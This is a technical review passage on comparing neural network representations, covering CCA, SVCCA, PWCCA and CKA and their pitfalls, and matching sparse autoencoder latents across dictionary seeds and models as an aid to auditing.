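In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) objected to the plain average in the last step. They compared layers during training with their final versions and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues interpreted the stable directions as signal and the drifting ones as noise, and argued that averaging both understates how much two networks have in common.

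Their alternative, *projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, z_j\rangle\right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of values that canonical direction $i$ takes over all the inputs, and $z_j$ is the corresponding list for neuron $j$.

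They used this measure on two groups of five networks with the same architecture. One group learned CIFAR-10 with its true labels, and the other with a single set of shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorizing the images. Both groups reached almost zero training error. In the early layers, the networks were about equally similar whichever labels they had learned. In the later layers, the generalizing networks were much more alike than the memorizing ones. Two memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to a generalizing network, even though they had learned the same labels.

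This experiment is some of the best evidence for the intuition behind auditing shared features first. A regularity in the data pushes separate networks towards similar representations, while there seem to be many unrelated ways to memorize. But the experiment also supports the rival proposal, because if a model has memorized a rare response to a particular phrase, the result gives no reason to expect another network to represent it similarly, even one trained on the same phrase. The experiment also compared whole networks that could only memorize with networks that had something to generalize from, whereas a single language model both memorizes and generalizes. The generalizing networks still differed considerably in their later layers.

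Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks converge to more similar solutions. Across widths, the distance between networks of the same width had a correlation of $-0.96$ with test accuracy. Width also improves accuracy, so this correlation doesn't show that similarity itself makes networks better.

In another experiment, 200 networks with the same architecture fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, although all had similar training loss. An auditor who compares a model with networks trained at another learning rate may therefore find fewer shared features for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

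### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, rejected CCA's indifference to scale. Training by gradient descent does depend on the scale of directions, and the largest directions are similar across seeds, so a measure that ignores scale throws away something real. They proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), whose linear version is

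$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert XY^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the centred activations of the two layers, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA can also be computed without comparing neurons. Each network has a table of the dot products between its activations for every pair of inputs, which measure how similar those activations are. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 in the example with $u$ and $v$ because rotating a layer doesn't change the dot products.

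Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten small convolutional networks that differed only in their seeds. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth.

| Measure | Unchanged by rotating a layer? | Unchanged by any invertible linear transformation? | Corresponding layers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | Yes | Yes | 1.4% |
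| SVCCA, average correlation | Yes | Only if the filter keeps the same subspace | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | No | No | 11.1% |
| Linear CKA | Yes | No | 99.3% |

Random guessing would find about one layer in ten, so SVCCA and PWCCA were of no use here. But the gap was specific to these networks. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure beat chance and CKA had little or no advantage.

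CKA also depends on few directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared mostly the directions of largest variance in their representations. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Two such networks can have a very high CKA score and still differ in most of the remaining dimensions.

### Too few inputs

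CCA needs many more inputs than neurons. Over $n$ inputs, a neuron is a list of $n$ numbers. If a layer has $n$ neurons whose lists are linearly independent, linear combinations of them can produce any list of $n$ numbers, including the activations of any neuron in any other network. Every canonical correlation is then 1, even if both layers contain random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with CCA's full invariance has this problem. It comes up in practice because some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images.

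CKA fails more gradually. For two unrelated layers, each with $d$ independent neurons of equal variance, the expected CKA on $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(n+d)$, so two layers of 1,000 neurons compared on 1,000 inputs score about 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this the width confounder in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They also describe a confounder from depth. Researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the best score, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

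Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations for one picture line up with the other network's activations for a different picture, and to recompute the score many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

When the reported score is the highest among many layer pairs, the same search over pairs has to be repeated for each shuffle. Shuffling tests whether two layers have anything in common, unlike the random rotation that Gurnee and colleagues used.

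The correction weakened part of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models become more alike as they grow, even when one processes pictures and another text. On 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. When similarity was measured by whether the two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. So the models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, but there is little evidence that they agree on the overall geometry.

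### Dominant directions and outliers

Suppose network A has the neurons $10u$ and $v$, and network B has $10u$ and $w$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are unrelated signals with variance 1. Half of each network's features are model-specific, and the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. But linear CKA is 0.9999, because the shared neuron $10u$ has 100 times the variance of $v$ or $w$. SVCCA does even worse, with a score of exactly 1, because $10u$ explains just over 99% of each network's variance and the filter therefore discards both model-specific features.

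CKA can also be far too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that if two sets of activations are identical except for one input, moving that input's activation far enough away brings their CKA close to zero when there are many inputs. The network's output need not change, since the next layer may ignore the direction of the move. They also proved that moving two classes further apart can lower CKA while the same linear classifier still works on both versions with the same margins.

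Other harmless changes have similar effects. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise can suppress the CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can reduce CKA to zero. Such duplicates are common among the shared neurons in GPT-2.

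Outliers occur in real networks too. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) examines large image networks in which long runs of consecutive layers look almost identical under CKA. This pattern arose because a small group of images produced very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Removing the 10% most dominant images from the comparison eliminated the pattern in all three training runs examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough.

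Model-specific directions can be more than noise. The direction with the most variance in those layers differed from seed to seed, but it tracked a real property of the pictures. An auditor who looked only at what the two networks shared would have missed it. The blue-background direction seems to have been harmless, though, since Nguyen and colleagues trained networks that had no such dominant direction and were no less accurate on new pictures.

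### Tests against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether the measures respond to changes that affect behaviour but not to other changes. They worked mainly with BERT, an early language model. They also added a third measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the difference left after rotating one layer to fit the other as closely as possible.

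PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer in its own network. CKA, however, missed large changes to a layer. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how many they had to delete before the layer was less similar to the original than a layer from a different seed was. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the directions. By then, a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The threshold was about 85% with the Procrustes distance and about 55% with PWCCA.

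They then computed the rank correlation between each distance and differences in behaviour across many models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger distance always goes with a larger difference in behaviour.

| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
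| Fine-tuning seed | Inference where shared words mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Inference with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Inference with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is encouraging for audits. Those models behaved alike on ordinary examples and very differently on the misleading ones, and distances computed from ordinary examples alone captured some of that difference. The last two rows are closer to an auditor's usual situation, where the models are trained separately and the auditor is looking for an unusual behaviour. The measures were nearly useless in those tests. Ding and colleagues note that accuracy varied less in those tests, which may have made the differences harder to detect.

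Later work has not found a measure that is clearly best. *ReSi* (2024) is a larger benchmark that compares similarity scores with differences in accuracy and in outputs, among other tests. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used ReSi to compare new measures with 24 existing ones, across 14 architectures with ten seeds each, and reports that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task.

Any such measure may be limited in what it can show about function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows analytically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but different functions, or the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function. The two papers probably disagree about sufficiency because they define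 function differently. The second measures it by stitching, which passes one network's activations through a trained connecting layer into the rest of another network. Stitching tests what the other network could do with the representation, while Braun and colleagues consider what each network does with its own.

Braun and colleagues also found that networks whose function withstands noise in their weights have much less freedom in their representations and must use task-specific ones. If this carries over to large models, agreement between networks may indicate robust computation, not just similar outputs.

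### From a score to a list

CCA and SVCCA are more useful than CKA for choosing which features to audit because they produce a ranked list of directions before anyone averages the correlations into one score. Each canonical direction assigns a value to every input, so an auditor can collect the inputs with the highest values and try to interpret the direction, as with a neuron. The directions at the top of the list are those the two networks share, while directions with high variance and a low canonical correlation are candidates for what is specific to one network. CKA gives one score for a whole layer, so an auditor can't use a score of 0.9 for layer 12 to decide which of its features to read first. At most, an auditor could use low CKA scores to choose which layers to examine, after calibrating the scores and checking for outliers.

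The directions on the list need not be features. In the first example, both canonical correlations are 1, so CCA could equally return $u$ and $v$, $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, or any other rotation of them. Whenever several correlations are nearly equal, CCA identifies the subspace reliably but picks the directions within it more or less arbitrarily, so it can return two uninterpretable mixtures of two interpretable features.

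SVCCA is also likely to discard rare features. For example, a layer might have 1,000 neurons, each with variance 1, and a feature that responds to a trigger phrase on one token in a million, at 50 times a typical neuron's standard deviation. The feature's variance would be only 0.0025, or 0.00025% of the layer's total. SVCCA's filter can discard up to 1% of the total, so it could remove this feature. Plain CCA would keep it, but only if the text sample included the trigger phrase.

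Finally, CCA can return no more directions than the smaller layer has neurons. If superposition is common, a layer of a few thousand neurons may hold millions of features, so most of them can't have their own canonical direction.

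## Matching sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can find far more directions than a layer has neurons, so it avoids the limit on CCA. It also shows when each direction is active. But a mismatch between two networks' latents may come from the dictionaries rather than the networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be a layer's activations at one token. An SAE with $m$ latents computes

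$$z_k = \max(0,\; w_k\cdot x + \beta_k), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\, d_k$$

The encoder vector $w_k$ and the bias $\beta_k$ determine how strongly latent $k$ activates. The decoder vector $d_k$, which has length 1, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the vectors and biases to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k z_k$$

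The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero on any given token. If decoder vectors could have any length, training could lower the penalty without zeroing more latents, by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the activations. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations at each token.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a common feature produces the activations $(3, 4)$. A dictionary with the decoder vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ can rebuild this exactly using either the first two latents at strengths 3 and 4, which add up to 7, or the third alone at strength 5. The penalty is lower for the third latent alone, so a direction that occurs often tends to get its own latent even if it doesn't line up with any neuron.

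Auditors prefer latents to neurons because a latent more often responds to one recognizable thing. Latents also match better between networks. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with a similarly sized Mamba model, which carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention heads. Fewer than 15% of neurons had a match with a correlation above 0.4, while over 55% of latents had one above 0.7. The average best correlation was 0.29 for neurons and 0.68 for latents. Random baselines were 0.08 for neurons and just under 0.2 for latents, so chance explains little of the gap.

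### Two dictionaries for one network

The simplest test of an SAE's reliability is to train it twice on the same network, changing only the dictionary seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, training two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched latents one to one between the SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They called a latent shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

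By this rule, the two SAEs had only 42% of their latents in common. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared about 30%. The matching method does not explain the low overlap, since free matching gives nearly the same figure. Chance does not inflate the figure much either, because in the 768 dimensions of the Pythia layer, the best of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent.

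Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would have remained unmatched. So the chance of reappearing must vary greatly between latents, and some recur in almost every SAE while others hardly ever do. The unmatched share also seemed to level off above zero as the number of seeds grew.

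The most frequently active latents recurred in all nine SAEs and the least active in only one, but many unmatched latents were active more often than the average shared one. Unmatched latents were also often interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label each latent, then scored how well the label predicted where the latent was active. Shared latents scored higher on average, but one unmatched latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and responded to fragments of words. An auditor who kept only shared latents would discard the citation latent, and an auditor who trained only the other SAE might never see it.

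Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's training objective, which has many local optima. They suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space. On that view, a latent's absence from a second dictionary is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the feature.

### What dictionary size does to the figure

Much smaller dictionaries can agree almost completely. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 15 latents on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's written reasoning to find broad categories of reasoning step. Across five dictionary seeds, 93.3% of latents (14 out of 15) had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

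A dictionary with 15 latents can represent only the largest patterns in the data, and there are few good ways to do that. A larger dictionary can split each pattern into narrower ones, and different seeds can split it differently. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents to SAEs on the same layer. It also fell when they let more latents activate at once, and rose with longer training.

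Dictionary size probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 93.3% and 30%, since the two studies also used different models, kinds of activation and, to a lesser extent, matching rules. A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean more shared features. Thirty percent of 131,000 latents is about 39,000 features, compared with 14 in the small dictionary. An auditor could read 14 labels in a few minutes, but a dictionary that small would be unlikely to have a separate category for a response to one rare phrase.

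The type of SAE also affects agreement, though researchers disagree about how. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent in their settings. The results may differ because the studies had different numbers of dead latents (latents that never activate). For now, an auditor can't assume that either type is more reliable.

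### Matching latents from different networks

Wang, Ge and colleagues also measured how much agreement is lost at each stage. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model, recorded the latents' activations on a million tokens, and found each Pythia latent's best match across all layers of the comparison model.

| What differs from the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation |
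|---|---|
| Dictionary seed only | 0.806 |
| Dictionary and network seed | 0.725 |
| Dictionary, network and architecture (Mamba) | 0.681 |

Perfect agreement would give 1, so the largest drop comes from retraining the SAE on the same network. Changing the network seed lowers the average by a further 0.08, and changing the architecture by another 0.04. Correlations aren't additive, so these differences only roughly indicate how much each cause contributes. Still, they suggest that an auditor who trained one SAE per network would attribute many mismatches to the networks that actually come from the SAEs.

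Individual latents varied widely around these averages. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. For over 60%, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of that in the second Pythia model, so the change of architecture hardly affected them. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend this latent-by-latent comparison because latents for complex ideas tend to correlate less, even when the two networks represent the idea equally well. A latent with a best correlation of 0.5 in both comparison models may just be complex, but a best correlation of 0.9 in the second Pythia model and 0.5 in Mamba suggests a difference between the architectures.

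A similar comparison would help find model-specific features. The best candidates are latents that reappear in several dictionaries trained on the audited network with different seeds, and that have no good match in any dictionary trained on the other networks. A latent that appears in only one dictionary could be an accident of SAE training.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how matched latents are arranged relative to each other. They paired latents by activation correlation, then applied SVCCA to the decoder vectors, treating each pair as one data point. A high score means, roughly, that a linear map can take many of one model's decoder directions to their partners in the other model. The score was 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009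 for randomly paired latents. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave a lower score of 0.195, still far above its random baseline.

These scores describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This usually left only 10–30% of the pairs. The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens of text, so a latent that activates once in 100,000 tokens would probably have had no activations to correlate. The result is good evidence that the latents two models clearly share have a similar layout, but it provides almost no evidence about rare latents.

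### Correspondence after a rotation

Lan and colleagues needed a measure that ignores rotations because the residual stream has no fixed orientation. Two networks could represent the same feature in unrelated directions, and the cosine similarity between the feature's two decoder vectors would then be near zero.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different network seeds. He took an SAE trained on one copy and applied it to the residual streams of the others. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. From the third layer on, the scores were negative. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned each pair of networks:

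$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_2 O - A_1\rVert_F$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two networks' centred activations on the same tokens, with one row per token. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the other networks.

This correction is useful and takes little compute, but it doesn't show that individual latents correspond. McCann also measured whether each latent activated on the same tokens in both networks. With the correction, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so most of the disagreement between individual latents remained. In a smaller test model, the SAE explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A good reconstruction can therefore come from matching the mean and covariance of the activations, without matching the features.

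One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Separately trained SAEs on different Pythia networks had an average best decoder cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. If the networks' directions differed by a random rotation, as he argues, the best cosines should be below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same directions and stayed close to them. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a plain-language account of the work, McCann especially invites scrutiny of the claim that the rotation is random, and says the findings have not been tested on models above 10 billion parameters.

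### Training one dictionary on several models

Another approach is to build the correspondence into the SAE. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single set of latents on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard image classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same latents. At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$, and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of every model $j$:

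$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(W^{(i)}\left(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)}\right)\right), \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$$

An SAE can be trained jointly on several models, with a loss that sums the reconstruction errors over all of them. Each latent then has a decoder vector for each model, so latents don't have to be matched across models afterwards. Joint training found latents for colours, textures, object parts and whole objects, including some shared ones that SAEs trained on individual models had missed.

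The common numbering doesn't establish that all three models have the feature. An auditor can check by encoding each model's activations separately for the same pictures and seeing whether the latent activates on the same ones. The loss also favours shared features, because a latent that helps reconstruct activations from three models lowers it more than one that helps with a single model. The method is therefore suited to cataloguing common features but poor at finding a feature that exists only in the audited model. Crosscoders, a related kind of jointly trained SAE, can sort latents into shared and model-specific ones.

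### Testing what matched latents do

Two latents can write the same direction and still activate on different inputs. Decoder cosine ignores this difference, so Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares what happens when each latent is absent. His output test has three steps:

1. Subtract a latent's contribution from every token at one layer, run the rest of the network, and record the change in the output, $\delta$.
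2. Do the same with the latent's match in an SAE trained on that layer from another seed, and record the change $\delta'$.
3. Add up the squared difference between the changes over a set of images, and divide it by the squared size of the first change.

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the difference can be at most half the size of the first change. For example, a match just passes if ablating it has the same effect at half the strength.

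Li ran the test on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, he trained five SAEs, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched every sampled latent with a partner in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Sampled latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
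| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second SAE's decoder directions were random and fixed during training, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Passing therefore depends on pairing the right latents. Li chose the 0.25 bound himself, but at bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, far more pairs still passed in the layer-11 DINOv2 setting than in the layer-6 one.

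Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, so a rule like Paulo and Belrose's would have missed none of them. But it would also have accepted many pairs that failed. Of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7, 41% failed at DINOv2 layer 6, 21% in SigLIP and 11% at DINOv2 layer 11.

The test also measures the effect of dictionary size more cleanly. Li developed it on DINOv2 layer 11 using SAEs with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the number of latents on the same layer raised the pass rate to 70%.

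Li tested whether many of the failures were features that one SAE represents with a single latent and another splits across several. For each ablation, Li tried to reproduce the effect with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE. This rescued very few of the poorly matched latents, at most 11 in any setting. The result is in slight tension with work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that subspaces can recur across dictionary seeds even when single latents do not.

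### Why similar directions are not enough

Running the later layers for every pair takes time, so Li also compares what two latents add at the layer where the ablation happens. Suppose they have activations $z$ and $z'$ on a token and decoder vectors $d$ and $d'$. Because both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between their contributions is

$$\lVert z'd'-zd\rVert^2 = z^2+z'^2-2zz'(d\cdot d')$$

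Summing over all tokens and dividing by the sum of $z^2$ gives the layer error:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. Li predicts that a pair will pass the output test if its layer error is at most 0.25.

Take a pair with $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$. The directions nearly coincide, the latents activate in much the same places, and their overall strengths are equal. The layer error is

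$$1+1-2(0.95)(0.9) = 0.29$$

so the pair misses the bound. Changing the strength of the second latent can't rescue it. The best possible ratio is $r = c\rho$, which leaves an error of $1-(c\rho)^2$, or about 0.27 here.

By the same formula, a cosine threshold of 0.7 is loose. Even if two latents activate identically, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves a layer error of at least $1-0.7^2 = 0.51$. Meeting the bound requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87, and more if the activations differ at all. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, so such latents are probably related, but an auditor shouldn't assume that ablating one has the same effect as ablating the other.

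The layer error wrongly predicted the output test's result for only 23–34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57–86 for a rule based on the two cosines. At DINOv2 layer 6, computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair beyond the work common to both methods, while running the later layers took about 1.1 seconds. An auditor could therefore screen all pairs by layer error and run the output test only on the latents that matter most. Later layers can magnify a small difference, so this screen can miss pairs that fail the output test. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and it failed again on new images.

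Li's experiments used only vision models and changed only the dictionary seed. The test could also be applied to separately trained networks if their outputs are comparable, as with two language models that assign probabilities to the same set of tokens. Measuring the layer error would first require aligning the networks, for example with McCann's rotation.

### Training dictionaries to agree

Since dictionaries disagree so much, several researchers have changed the training method to make them more consistent. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three dictionary seeds. With the penalty, the share of live latents that met a strict matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's rose from under 2% to about 35%.

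Most of the latents died, though. In the setting Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents perhaps doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), which is a much smaller gain than the rise from 2% to 35%. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

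Some evidence suggests that the surviving latents are also more useful. Adding a latent's direction to the model's activations changed the text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials for the regularized SAE, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. This comparison covers only latents for which a language model could produce a valid label, which were 185 of the 300 sampled from the regularized SAE and all 300 from the ordinary one.

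*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In practice, the method averages a fixed set of cluster centres $C$ using weights $W$, so the dictionary is $D = WC$. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance from this average. The motivation was that small changes to the training data could produce a very different dictionary.

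Brzozowski and Chung found that the reported stability came mainly from starting every run with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, which made the dictionaries agree perfectly before training. When they gave the runs different starting directions, the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart fell from 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary, unconstrained TopK SAEs, it fell to 0.17.

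They also started an ordinary SAE from the same cluster centres. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched latents at the end of training; lower values mean closer agreement.

| SAE and starting point | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, common start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, common start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary SAEs with a common starting point agreed best in both cases. The archetypal constraint therefore did not improve stability here, and it worsened reconstruction. The experiments covered one class of pictures and one layer of a small language model, and the constraint may work better elsewhere.

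Brzozowski and Chung describe another way to overstate agreement. If a layer's average activation is far from zero, directions built from its raw activations all point partly towards that average, so unrelated latents can look similar. In the language model, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which fell to almost zero after the researchers subtracted the mean.

A shared initialization can affect ordinary SAEs too. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed, so agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect that seed. A method called Mutual Feature Regularization explicitly makes agreement part of the objective by training several SAEs in parallel and pushing them towards similar features.

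Agreement is evidence about the network only if the dictionaries could have disagreed. A training method that always returned the same dictionary would produce perfect agreement regardless of what the network had learned. Starting the SAEs from different directions and checking whether they still converge addresses the most obvious problem, which is that they may agree because they started alike. If a method kills latents, the fair comparison is with an ordinary SAE that has the same number of live ones. SAEs trained with weight regularization do converge from different starting directions, but they have not yet been compared with ordinary SAEs in this way. A common start is still useful because it helps an auditor carry labels over when retraining a dictionary, but the matches it produces shouldn't raise a latent's priority in the audit.

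## Whether shared features matter more to what a network does

The main argument for auditing shared features first is that they matter more to what a network does. To test this, researchers rank features by agreement, remove some from the top and some from the bottom, and compare the effects on the network. Three studies of this kind found that shared features matter more. A fourth, which covers far more networks, found almost no relationship between agreement and importance, though it measured importance differently.

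### Erasing neurons in translation networks

Bau and colleagues ran the first direct test. They trained 18 networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English, three into each of five languages, and the other three only copied English text. Each of the three networks for a task was trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences. The networks used an architecture older than the transformer. Its encoder turns each source word into a list of activations, and its decoder produces the translation from those lists. Bau and colleagues tested the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer.

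Let $x_i^m$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in network $m$, $\mathbf{x}^m$ the activations of all 500 neurons, and $\rho$ the correlation. The researchers ranked neurons in three ways:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\;m'\neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

$$\mathrm{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m'\neq m}\;\max_{j} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

$$\mathrm{LinReg}(x_i^m;\,m') = \min_{w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(x_i^m - w^\top \mathbf{x}^{m'} - b\right)^2\right]$$

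If a neuron's best correlations in three other networks are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its MaxCorr is the highest, 0.9, and its MinCorr is the lowest, 0.3. LinReg is the error left after predicting the neuron from all the neurons in another network, so a low value counts as agreement even if the other network spreads the information over many neurons. The fourth ranking uses SVCCA and orders directions by canonical correlation.

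Bau and colleagues erased neurons by running the encoder, setting the chosen activations to zero at every word, and letting the decoder translate from what remained. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In an English–Spanish network, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points under each of the three neuron rankings, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. Erasing just the top five SVCCA directions lowered it by 15 points. Other language pairs showed the same pattern.

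The top and bottom sets were the same size and came from the same layer, so neither factor explains the gap between them. But the experiment compared only the two ends of each ranking. It didn't include 50 random neurons, or the 50 whose activations vary most, so some of the gap could come from the bottom neurons being unusually inactive. Also, if a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, setting it to zero gives the decoder an input unlike any it saw in training. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average would remove the neuron's information without this problem.

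Many of the top neurons track basic information about the input. In the English–Spanish network, a word's position in the sentence explained more than 60% of the variance in eight of the ten neurons with the highest MinCorr. LinReg and SVCCA mostly found neurons and directions that track which word the network is processing. A translation network can't translate well without word order or word identity, so erasing this information ruins the output. The experiment is good evidence that agreement finds parts that every translation network needs.

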